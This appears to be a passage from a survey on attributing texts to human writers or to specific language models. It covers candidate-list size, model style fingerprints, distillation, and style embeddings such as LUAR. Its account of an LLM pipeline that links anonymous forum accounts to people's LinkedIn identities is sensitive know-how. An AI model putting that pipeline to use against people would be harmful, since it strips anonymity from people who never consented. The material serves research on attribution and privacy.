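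The type of material can matter more than the length of the list. Every method scored a perfect 1.00 on interviews and speeches by students, with both 10 and 50 speakers. On phone calls about set topics, the n-gram classifier scored 0.33 with 10 speakers and 0.09 with 100.

Language models can also do the attribution. Mikros describes one system that was about 85% accurate with ten authors of blogs or film reviews, given one reference sample from each. Another system, also given one sample per author, was right about two-thirds of the time with hundreds of authors of computer code. A prompt can't hold samples from hundreds of authors at once, so the second system ran a tournament among small groups of candidates, with the winners advancing to the next round. Because the two systems were tested on different material, their results don't show how much the longer list reduced accuracy.

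### Why a longer list causes more errors

An attribution method normally picks the candidate whose samples are most similar to the disputed text. Adding a name can never bring the true writer's samples any closer to the text, but it may add somebody who is closer still. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen stranger's samples resemble the text more than the true writer's do. If the strangers are independent of one another, the method is right on a list of N people with probability

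P(correct) = (1 − q)^(N − 1).

For a text with q = 0.01, this is 91% with 10 candidates and 37% with 100, but almost zero with 1,000. The accuracy of real methods declines much more slowly, probably because q varies enormously between texts. Many people write paragraphs similar in style to a bland one, but a paragraph full of unusual habits may have no close match among thousands of people. The table shows what happens to three kinds of text.

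| | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland text (q = 0.1) | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Fairly distinctive text (q = 0.001) | 99% | 37% | 0% |
| Very distinctive text (q = 0.00001) | 100% | 99% | 37% |
| Average | 79% | 45% | 12% |

Average accuracy falls by about 33 percentage points each time the list grows a hundredfold. As the list gets longer, bland texts are the first to be misattributed, and the most distinctive ones are still attributed correctly. Accuracy falls by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase because q is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. More text or better clues can reduce this loss by making q smaller.

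### Searching tens of thousands of people

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured this decline on far longer lists in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. All of these people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their Hacker News pages, so the correct matches were known. Before the test, the researchers used a language model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts.

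Their method has four steps. A language model first summarises each account as a short biography. An embedding model then turns the biographies into lists of numbers, and a search finds the 100 forum accounts closest to a given LinkedIn profile. Next, a language model picks the most likely account from this shortlist, or none. Finally, a stronger model checks the chosen pair and assigns a confidence level to the match.

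Lermen and colleagues accepted only matches above a confidence threshold, set so that 90% of the accepted matches were correct. Recall is the share of the 987 people whom the method matched correctly at that threshold. The researchers compared the full method with a version that stops after the search and takes the closest account.

| Accounts to choose from | Recall, full method | Recall, search only |
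|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

Recall falls along a fairly straight line when one plots it against the logarithm of the list's length. For the full method, Lermen and colleagues fitted

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N),

so each tenfold increase costs about 9 percentage points. The search alone loses about 14. This pattern is what the simple model predicts when some people are far more distinctive than others, though the study didn't test that explanation. If the line continued, the full method would still find 45% of people among a million accounts and the search alone would find 12%. Those two figures are extrapolations, and the study treats such estimates as coarse.

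The full method holds up better because its search step only has to put the right account somewhere on the shortlist, not rank it first. The language models can then compare the few candidates in detail. In a related experiment on Reddit, the search ranked the right account first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time.

These results are much better than one would expect from HANSEN's, but the two can't be compared directly. Authorship attribution usually tries to exclude the subject of a text so that a method has to rely on style. Lermen and colleagues instead matched people mainly by what they had said about their jobs, cities and hobbies. In the Reddit experiment, they told the model to leave out traits such as sarcasm or swearing because these were too common to be useful. They also had whole accounts, whereas an investigator may have only a single letter. As they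 acknowledge, people who openly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

Even within this study, the amount of evidence mattered more than the length of the list. Three of its experiments used about 10,000 candidates each. The LinkedIn test had a recall of 63.2%. The first Reddit experiment split each user's comments into an earlier and a later account, at least a year apart, and the method correctly matched 67.3% of the pairs. The other Reddit experiment used only users' opinions of films, taken from different discussion groups, and recall was just 8.5%. It ranged from 3.1% among users who had mentioned only one film in both places to 48.1% among those who had mentioned ten or more of the same films.

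All these figures assume that the right person is on the list. Lermen and colleagues also calculated what happens when many of the people searched for are missing from it. Let π be the share who are present. Then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR).

TPR is the share of those present whom the method matches correctly, and FMR is the share it matches to someone else. FPIR is the share of absent people for whom it names anyone. As π falls, the last term grows, and the method has to require much stronger evidence before naming anyone to keep its precision at 90%. Even when only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match, simplified versions of the method could still find about 9% of the users who had one.

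### Why people and models differ

Long candidate lists are mainly a problem when identifying human authors. Desai and colleagues point out that naming a model means choosing among a few dozen plausible candidates, while there are countless possible human writers, each of whom has left much less text.

But adding a model to the list can reduce accuracy more than adding a person. A new model is often the direct successor of one already listed, from the same lab and with similar training, so its q is likely to be high, whereas a new person resembles the true writer only by chance. This may be why short lists of models can be harder than long lists of people. HANSEN's best method for tennis had a macro-F1 of 0.84 with 100 players and an average of 68 samples each. Smith and colleagues' best method had about 0.73 with 12 models and one human class, despite having 250,750 texts from every model.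 The texts and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but difficulty evidently didn't rise in proportion to the number of candidates.

Without a large mixed test, we can roughly estimate accuracy by splitting attribution into two decisions, first whether a person or a model wrote the text and then which one. Suppose a method gets the first decision right for 98% of texts. When it does, it names the right person among 100 for 80% of human texts and the right model among 12 for 70% of machine texts. Its overall accuracy would then be about 78% for people (0.98 × 0.80) and 69% for models (0.98 × 0.70). If the list grows to 10,000 people and the 80% falls to 50%, accuracy for people would drop to 49%. Accuracy for models would stay at 69%, because the method considers the new names only for texts it has already judged to be human.

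This estimate depends on the first decision staying reliable, and HANSEN's mixed lists are too short to confirm that. The estimate would also fail for texts like Gemini 3 Pro's copied reviews, which a classifier often classifies as human. On a closed list, every text mistaken for human is attributed to a real person who didn't write it.

A large mixed test would also need more than one overall score. With 10,000 people and 12 models, the models would contribute only about 0.1% of the macro-F1, so a method could fail on all 12 and barely change the average. Separate scores for people and models would reveal this failure, and a confusion matrix would show how often a model's text was attributed to a person.

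## Why can some language models be named and others not?

A method can name the model behind a text only if the text contains patterns that other models' texts lack and the method has information linking those patterns to that model. A classifier trained on samples from every candidate learns this link in training, so its errors mostly mean that two models write alike. A method with no candidate list can also fail because it has too little information about the model. The evidence below is about naming models, and any human-written texts in it are grouped into one class regardless of author.

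### Where a model's style comes from

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) collected 11,000 replies to the same prompts from each of five 2024 chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. A language model fine-tuned to predict which of the five had written a reply was right for 97.1% of the replies held back from training, compared with 20% for guessing. A similar classifier for four smaller open models stayed at least 88% accurate on prompts from other datasets, so the patterns it had learned were not tied to one kind of question.

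These models learned from much of the same web text, including Wikipedia, so overlapping data alone doesn't make them write alike. The settings that control how randomly a model picks its next word don't explain the differences either. When Sun and colleagues varied only those settings on a single model, a classifier could barely tell the outputs apart.

Fine-tuning has a much larger effect. A lab first trains a base model to continue ordinary text, then fine-tunes it on example answers and feedback so that it behaves like an assistant. Two experiments show how much of a model's style can come from those example answers.

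In one experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same dialogues, which ChatGPT had written. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In another, they fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, how similarly the two models wrote depended on whose answers they had learned from.

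Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Labs use it to pass on abilities cheaply, and these experiments show that it also passes on style.

### What a classifier recognises

Some of the habits are easy to see. GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often began by referring to the prompt, with phrases like "according to the text". Claude also used "the" and "and" less than the other models did. For the chat models, the first word or word fragment of a reply was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy. Many of these habits are specific to chat, though, and a news article or short story is unlikely to begin with "Certainly!"

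To find out which features mattered, Sun and colleagues altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the replies | Accuracy, five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
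| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Formatting such as headings, bold text and bullet points is a strong clue, but removing it along with the punctuation lowered the classifier's accuracy by only two percentage points. Asking four smaller models to write in plain text lowered accuracy somewhat more, from 96.3% to 91.4%. Word choice carries most of the information, since a classifier could still identify the model after word order was removed.

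The results for paraphrased and translated text are more surprising, because a second model had replaced most of the wording. Sun and colleagues conclude that models also differ in what they say. This is probably right, since even one-paragraph summaries gave nearly three times the accuracy of guessing. But a paraphrase also keeps the order of the points and roughly the amount of detail, so some of the 91.4% accuracy may come from how a model organises an answer.

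Each new classifier was trained on thousands of paraphrased or translated replies, labelled with the original model. The results therefore don't show that a classifier can identify the model behind an altered text without this training. An investigator with one paraphrased text usually has no such samples, and a classifier trained on ordinary replies might do much worse.

### Close relatives are harder to separate

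The five chat models came from five different labs, so identifying the lab was enough to identify the model. The 97.1% accuracy is therefore evidence that labs can be told apart. When Sun and colleagues used four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The two middle sizes were the hardest pair to tell apart, at 63.1%. Models in one series usually share their training data and methods, which leaves fewer differences to find.

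A shared base model can have a similar effect across labs. In La Cava and colleagues' study of news articles in 18 languages, Llama 2 and Vicuna were among the hardest models to identify when a classifier trained on English was tested on other languages. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama, which may explain the difficulty.

That study also tested whether a model's habits carry over from one language to another. The table shows macro-F1 for one of the best classifiers, a fine-tuned version of the small open model Qwen3-4B. Guessing would score 0.125.

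| Training languages | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Russian | Greek | Chinese | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Russian | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| English, Spanish and Russian | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| All 18 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

A classifier trained on Spanish worked almost as well on Portuguese but was useless on Chinese. Russian was the best single language to train on and English was the worst. No method trained only on English scored above 0.43 overall. La Cava and colleagues suggest that Russian's many word endings lead a classifier to learn deeper patterns than English does. Other Slavic languages had a similar advantage, which fits that idea. But eight of the 18 test languages are Slavic, so some of the advantage comes from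 testing on closely related languages.

Classifiers trained on all 18 languages identified GPT-3.5, Cohere's Aya and Meta's OPT most easily and made slightly more errors with Mistral, Eagle and Vicuna. In languages they had not been trained on, classifiers defaulted to certain models. Those trained on English attributed too many texts to OPT, and those trained on Russian attributed too many to Eagle.

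### Naming a model without a list

Desai and colleagues tested whether current models can name the source of a text without training for the task. They had 34 models from 11 labs write 2,542 short stories, news articles and op-eds, giving every model the same 25 prompts per genre. Five models then read the texts one at a time, with no candidate list, samples or web access, and named the lab, family and exact model as precisely as they could.

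| Attributing model | Right lab: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right lab: texts from the other eight labs | Right family, all texts | Right exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

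Fable 5.2 named the wrong lab for only two of 973 texts from the three largest labs. Both errors were on texts by Claude Opus 5.5, so it had no advantage on text from its own lab. Opus 5.5 also named the right lab for 95% of texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% by Gemini 4 Argon, although both models came out after it. A new model from these labs evidently keeps enough of its predecessors' style for another model to identify the lab.

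Language mattered much less here than for the trained classifiers. On op-eds in seven other languages, including Bulgarian and Japanese, Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98.2% of texts from the three largest labs, compared with 99.1% in English. It still did poorly on texts from the other eight labs, naming the right lab for 15.8% of them.

The 99.8% is a recall figure, so it doesn't show how often an answer of "Anthropic", "Google" or "OpenAI" is correct. Fable 5.2 named Anthropic for 587 texts, but Claude had written only 297 of them, a precision of 51%. Precision for OpenAI was 39%. Almost all the wrong answers were for texts from the other eight labs, which made up more than 60% of the collection.

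Fable 5.2 attributed 290 of the other labs' 1,569 texts to Anthropic, or about 18%, so its precision would be higher in a collection with fewer such texts. Suppose Claude wrote 30% of the machine texts in a collection and the other eight labs' models wrote 10%. With the same error rates, about 94% of the "Anthropic" answers would be correct. An investigator therefore needs to know roughly how common these smaller labs' models are before relying on an "Anthropic" answer.

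### Lab, family or exact model

When Fable 5.2 got the lab right, it also got the family right about two-thirds of the time, but the exact model less than a fifth of the time. It was much better at identifying older models. It named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, about 24% of texts from the seven released in the second half of that year, and only one of the 1,792 texts from 2026 models.

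Fable 5.2 usually named an older model from the same lab instead. This doesn't prove that the new version writes like the old one. A model learns what "GPT-5.4" refers to from published text by or about GPT-5.4, which takes time to accumulate. Its training data may not even contain the name of a model released after that data ends. A classifier trained on samples of the new versions might still separate them, as the classifier for the four sizes of Qwen2.5 partly did.

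For current models, the evidence supports naming the lab when it is Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and few texts in the collection come from elsewhere. Naming the model family is much less reliable. Naming the exact version of a recent model requires a known list of candidates and samples from each, and even then closely related versions are easy to confuse.

### How the three largest labs write

The attributing models also had to explain their answers, and the three best largely agreed on what each lab's writing is like.

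- GPT hedges its claims and points out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details. It likes aphorisms, uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the Oxford comma.
- Claude treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends quietly. It puts spaces around its dashes.
- Gemini piles up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, and it invents named sources in news articles. It mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

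Some of these habits affect what a text says, so removing them would take a serious rewrite. The punctuation is easier to remove, because a copy editor or a website's software could standardise it without changing a word. Fable 5.2 and Argon cite punctuation more than twice as often as Opus 5.5 does, but that doesn't show how far their accuracy depends on it, because a model's explanation may not give the real cause of its answer.

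*Style, Not Self* (2026), by Barkhordar and Thapa, attributes language models' success at naming the source of computer code to surface cues of this kind. Desai and colleagues summarise such work as showing that models can pick up on the cues, but that identification fails once researchers control for them. The result may not apply to prose, because code gives a writer fewer choices than a story does, but it is still a good reason to repeat the prose test with uniform punctuation.

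### Why Kimi K3 looks like Claude

Fable 5.2 recognises some smaller labs better than others. It named Mistral for 92% of texts by Mistral Large 3, but failed most strikingly on new models from two Chinese labs, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The three models best at attribution each attributed at least 89% of both models' texts to Claude. The table shows how often these three named the right lab for the two new models and earlier ones.

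| Model | Released | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 57% | 3% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93% | 51% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77% | 29% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

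One possible explanation is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs and K3 picked up Claude's stylistic habits, as the Qwen copies picked up Llama's and Gemma's. The other is that an attributing model gives a familiar name when it doesn't recognise a text. Claude is an obvious candidate, since models have probably seen a great deal of its writing.

Models certainly do fall back on default answers. GPT-6.1 Sol answered "OpenAI" for 1,808 of the 2,542 texts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never correctly identified texts from DeepSeek's own models. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed about 90% of Kimi K2's texts to Claude, although Fable 5.2 correctly attributed more than half of them to Moonshot.

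Fable 5.2's results make this a poor explanation for K3. It named Moonshot as the lab for most texts by K2.5 and K2.6, but for none by K3. K3 came out after Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff of June 2026, but so did several OpenAI and Google models whose lab Fable 5.2 named every time. If K3 still wrote like K2.6, Fable 5.2 should have named Moonshot at least some of the time. The same argument doesn't work for GLM-5.3, because Fable 5.2 had never been good at recognising Zhipu's models.

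For further evidence, Desai and colleagues split each explanation into separate observations, such as "dry wit", and had Opus 5.5 sort these into types without seeing which model had made them or which lab they pointed to. For most open models, the explanations for texts attributed to Claude included few of the traits that set Claude apart, which suggests that the attributing models were falling back on Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were the exceptions. All three attributing models noted Claude's dry wit in both models' texts, and Argon also noted Claude's spaced dashes and parenthetical asides.

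Those explanations could be rationalisations, since a model that has already chosen "Claude" may then find wit in the text to justify it. But Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed most of Kimi K2's texts to Claude, and they found far fewer of Claude's traits in those texts than in K3's. The answer was the same for both, so it can't alone explain the difference.

### A check that asks no model

Desai and colleagues also measured style directly, with a standard measure called Burrows' Delta. They counted the 150 most common words and 16 features such as dashes, question marks and sentence length. They then converted each count to a z-score, which shows how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average for the genre. The distance between models A and B is the average gap between their scores:

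Δ(A, B) = (1/166) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|,

where zᵢ(A) is A's average score on feature i over the prompts that both models answered. If A and B wrote identically, Δ would be 0. In practice, two random halves of one model's texts are about 0.2 apart.

The newest Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, while earlier models from the same labs were at least 0.27 away. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were closest to a Claude model, and the new Qwen and MiniMax models were closest to a GPT model. By this measure, the new models write almost as much like Claude or GPT as Claude and GPT write like themselves.

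The measure also helps explain the fallback answers. Among models from outside the three largest labs, the closer a model's style was to Claude's relative to GPT's, the more of its texts the attributing models assigned to Claude (a rank correlation of 0.85). When an attributing model can't identify a text's source, it therefore seems to name the familiar lab whose style is nearest, rather than a fixed default.

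Sun and colleagues found something similar when they removed one model at a time from a classifier's list. With Grok-2 removed, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's replies to ChatGPT. Such an answer identifies the most similar model on the list but doesn't explain the similarity.

### Was it distillation?

Desai and colleagues rely on reports by others to explain how Kimi K3 came to write like Claude, because resemblance alone can't show this. According to a joint advisory by US agencies, Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reports that Moonshot ran a distillation campaign against Claude between May and July 2026, and K3 came out in July. Anthropic also reports a 17-day campaign by Zhipu in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3's release in August. Anthropic competes with both labs, so its reports are not neutral evidence, but K3's style did change suddenly,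 as one would expect if the reports are true.

The case is weaker for GLM-5.3. The reports say that Zhipu distilled other models' cybersecurity abilities while developing it, and training on that material wouldn't obviously give a model Claude's wit, though the 17-day campaign may have collected other kinds of text too.

Qwen fits the reports less neatly. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude into Qwen3.5 through 3.7, on a larger scale than any other lab. Yet Fable 5.2 correctly named Alibaba for 89% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B, a model in that range. The attributing models mostly mistook the next generation, Qwen3.8, for GPT. According to the US advisory, Alibaba also distilled GPT-5, which could explain the later change. But if Anthropic's account is right, a lab can distil another's model on a large scale without losing its own recognisable style. The effect probably depends on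 what the lab copies, since answers to programming problems contain little of the style a model uses in short stories.

Inherited style is therefore the better explanation for Kimi K3, and a likely one for GLM-5.3. For most of the other open models mistaken for Claude, a fallback to the nearest familiar name is the better explanation. An answer of "Claude" may mean that the text came from Claude or from another lab's model that learned from Claude. Someone relying on that answer would send a complaint about a K3 text to Anthropic.

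### Is all AI prose becoming alike?

Models could also come to resemble one another without any lab copying a particular rival. Desai and colleagues cite one estimate that AI wrote 31% of the filtered web text from August 2026, so labs that train on the web now train partly on text written by one another's models. They also cite several studies in which different models wrote strikingly similar stories and arguments. Clark, Martin and Mahowald found that recent models from several labs share a dense style that people find hard to read, with features such as long strings of nouns.

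Desai and colleagues tested whether this shared density explained the resemblance to Claude and GPT by measuring density in six ways and removing its effect from their style scores. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to Claude, but K3's move towards Claude shrank to 48% of its original size and GLM-5.3's to 71%. About half of K3's apparent change may therefore be part of a general trend. The Qwen and MiniMax models' moves towards GPT hardly shrank.

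Density accounted for only 6% to 8% of the variation in a typical feature, so individual habits could explain much of the rest. Models can therefore become more alike in density, plots and arguments while Fable 5.2 still distinguishes the three largest labs almost perfectly.

Models are harder to tell apart when they only edit a person's text. Geng and colleagues used the same kind of classifiers as Sun and colleagues to identify which model had polished each abstract. The classifiers were about 80% to 90% accurate with two candidate models but only about 60% accurate with four, where guessing would give 25%. The polished abstracts kept much of the author's wording, and they also gave the classifiers less to learn from, with 2,000 per model instead of the 10,000 training replies that Sun and colleagues used.

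Geng and colleagues compared an older model from each lab with a newer one and found that the differences between labs were narrowing, which they say may mean that models are becoming more alike. They also found that the newer models' versions of the abstracts shared more words with the originals, so the differences may instead have narrowed because the newer models edited more lightly and left less of their own style to recognise.

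Characteristic words also change from model to model. "Delve" and "intricate" were once signs of ChatGPT, but newer models largely avoid them. Most of the models tested used "furthermore" often, but GPT-5 nano did not. A classifier that relies on such words needs new samples whenever a lab changes its models, even if their broader style stays the same.

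## How can one method recognise people and models from a few samples?

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from dozens to thousands of texts by each candidate. Models can generate that many on request, but for many people only a few are available. If the magazine has just two of Ben's columns, a method that needs thousands of samples can learn to recognise the models on its list but not Ben.

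Researchers have tried three approaches that could, in principle, treat people and models alike: comparing texts by style embedding, training a small language model for each writer, and showing samples to a large language model and asking it to choose the writer.

### Why human samples are scarce and sometimes not human

*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) used a collection of Amazon reviews in which about 135,000 people had written at least 100 reviews and about 500,000 had written at least 50. A method that needs more samples from each person can therefore cover fewer people.

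Recent samples may also contain AI text. ChatGPT passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in November 2022, and Mikros argues that it is now hard to assume that one person wrote any given document without a machine's help. An investigator can use only samples from before the launch, as Huang and colleagues advise. But this discards the writing closest in time to the disputed text, and a writer who started publishing in 2024 has no earlier samples. An investigator can also use a detector to remove texts that a model wrote outright, but this works less well for text that a model has only lightly edited, which Pangram, for one, deliberately labels as human.

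Samples from a model may be plentiful but unlike the disputed text, because the investigator usually doesn't know what the user asked the model to write.

### Learning to compare styles

The 2021 paper introduced LUAR, a neural network that turns a collection of texts by one writer into a list of 512 numbers. Its training is "contrastive", meaning that it learns from pairs of collections that do or don't share a writer. Each training step uses 256 collections, two by each of 128 people. Let zᵢ be the embedding of collection i, scaled to length 1, and let p be the other collection by the same person. The loss for collection i, which training tries to reduce, is

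Lᵢ = −log [ exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σ_k exp(zᵢ · z_k / τ) ],

where the sum runs over the 255 other collections. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct partner. The loss is close to zero when the partner is much more similar to i than anything else is, and large when a stranger's collection is closer. The constant τ, which Rivera Soto and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how much small differences matter. At that value, if the partner is 0.05 more similar than a stranger, the odds favour the partner by e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

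Because each training step involves different people, the network has to learn features that differ between writers but stay the same across one writer's texts, rather than a fixed list of names. It can then use these features to compare writers who were not in its training data.

To attribute a text, an investigator embeds the reference samples and averages each writer's embeddings into a centroid,

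c_w = (1/K) Σ f(xᵢ),

where K is the number of samples by writer w and f(xᵢ) is the embedding of sample i. (LUAR combines a writer's texts with a learned rule instead of a plain average, but for the same purpose.) The answer is the writer whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity to the embedding u of the disputed text:

cos(u, c_w) = (u · c_w) / (|u| |c_w|).

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Averaging K samples helps because each text has quirks of subject and mood. If these quirks are independent from text to text, the error they cause in the centroid shrinks with the square root of K, so 16 samples give a quarter of the error that one sample gives.

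### An example with two people and two models

Suppose embeddings have two numbers instead of 512, and the magazine has two samples from each of its four suspects. The unsigned film review, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, has the embedding (−0.5, 0.8).

| Writer | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Centroid | Cosine with the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.3) | −0.20 |
| Ben | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.64 |
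| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−0.6, 0.7) | (−0.8, 0.5) | (−0.7, 0.6) | 0.95 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | (−0.9, −0.1) | (−0.9, 0.3) | (−0.9, 0.1) | 0.62 |

For Claude, the calculation is (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6) / (0.943 × 0.922) = 0.95. This is the highest score, so the method correctly identifies Claude as the author. The calculation never uses the fact that Ana and Ben are people. Adding a fifth suspect, human or model, requires only a few samples and one more centroid, with no retraining.

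A single contaminated sample distorts attribution most for people with the fewest samples. Suppose Ben had Claude draft his second column, and its embedding is (−0.8, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.9). His centroid moves to (−0.3, 0.8) and its cosine with the review rises to 0.98, so the method attributes Claude's review to Ben. If the magazine had ten of his columns, and the nine he wrote himself averaged (0.3, 0.9), the same contaminated column would raise his score only to 0.72, and Claude would still come first.

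### How well style embeddings work on people

In the 2021 tests, LUAR had to match one half of a person's writing to the other half. The Amazon review test had 35,000 candidates, with 16 reviews in each collection, and the fan fiction test had 16,456, with one story in each. The table shows recall-at-8 as a percentage.

| Tested on | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Amazon | Trained on fan fiction |
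|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6 | 23.7 | 12.1 |
| Amazon | 68.9 | 82.5 | 28.9 |
| Fan fiction | 41.6 | 36.4 | 50.9 |

These results are strong for lists of this length, but some of the success on Amazon comes from subject matter, since people tend to review similar products. Simple word counts, with weights learned from Reddit, put the right reviewer in the top eight 43.7% of the time.

Rivera Soto and colleagues concluded that such representations are not universal. Training on Reddit transferred best, partly because the training data included a million Reddit users and partly, they think, because Reddit users write about more varied subjects. A network trained on one person's posts about both football and tax law can't rely on topic to recognise them.

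Having more samples helps a great deal. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested LUAR on bloggers. With one post on each side, a same-author pair scored higher than a different-author pair 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With five posts on each side, the figure was 96%.

LUAR remains competitive. Gupta and Ishihara compared six style embeddings before choosing one for their Amazon reviewers, and an original LUAR model did best. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), which studied people editing drafts by an OpenAI model, also chose LUAR because it was the best at identifying the study's participants. The paper notes that other embeddings may score higher on standard benchmarks.

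### From people to models

A network trained to tell people's writing apart might also be able to tell it from models' writing. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*. They used a version of LUAR trained on comments by five million Reddit users, with no text known to come from a model. They gave it ten texts by one model, such as ChatGPT or Llama 2, each at most 128 tokens long. It had to pick out other groups of ten texts by that model from among groups written by people.

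The method scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only settings where it wrongly flagged no more than 1% of the human groups. An embedding designed to capture meaning instead of style scored 0.72, and OpenAI's older detector, which had no samples of the target model, scored 0.59. With snippets of at most 32 tokens (ten come to roughly 240 words), the style embedding caught 95% of the model's groups and wrongly flagged 5.3% of the human ones.

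So ten short samples are enough to learn a model's style, at least for models of that generation. But the disputed texts also came in groups of ten, whereas an investigator often has only one. The paper reports that the method can also tell which of several models wrote something, and a plot of the embeddings shows different models in separate clusters. Its main scores, however, measure only how well the method separates machine text from human text. Even in the experiment with samples from several models, an answer counted as correct if the method recognised a text as machine-written, whichever model it matched.

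In one variation, Rivera Soto and colleagues treated people and models more equally. They continued the training with political posts, half written by people and half by two sizes each of GPT-2 and OPT, and counted each size as a separate author. The score fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.94. This is only slight evidence against joint training, because four weak models writing about politics offer little variety. The result does show that a network can learn about models' styles without seeing any model's text during training.

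### Separating style from subject

If Ana reviews only films and Ben writes only about football, a network can tell them apart without learning anything about style. To address this, Wegmann and colleagues (2022) trained their network to place two texts by one person on different subjects close together, and two texts by different people on the same subject far apart. In the 2024 tests it scored 0.93, slightly below LUAR, which was trained on text from far more people.

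*Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) instead uses paraphrase inversion, which means recovering a text's original wording from a paraphrase. The paraphrase already supplies the content, so the network mostly has to add style. The paper applies this to AI-text detection, but separating style from content matters at least as much for attribution, because a few samples by one person often share a subject.

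### Losses at the level of person or machine, family and model

A model has relatives in a way that a person's writing style usually doesn't. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeTeCtive*, built this into the training. They wanted two texts by the same model to be the most similar, followed by texts from the same family, then texts by any two models, and finally a machine text and a human one. For each level, the loss compares a set of texts that should be close to text q with a set K⁻ that should be further away:

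L_q = −log [ exp(s/τ) / ( exp(s/τ) + Σ_{k∈K⁻} exp(S(q,k)/τ) ) ].

Here S(q,k) is the cosine similarity between texts q and k, and s is the average similarity between q and the texts that should be close to it. The table shows which texts these are.

| Text q | Should be close to | Should be further from |
|---|---|---|
| By any person | All other human texts | All machine texts |
| By Claude Opus 5.5 | Other texts by Claude Opus 5.5 | Everything else |
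| By Claude Opus 5.5 | Texts by other Claude Opus models | Other families and people |
| By Claude Opus 5.5 | Texts by other families | People |

The last three losses have equal weight, and the first has three times as much, to balance human and machine texts. To classify a text, the method finds its nearest neighbours in a database of labelled texts. Anyone can extend the database without retraining the network. When Guo and colleagues added texts on subjects absent from the training data, average recall for people and machines rose from 82.6% to 89.6%. Adding texts by new models helped less, with recall rising from 92.2% to 93.0%, perhaps because the network could already recognise similar models.

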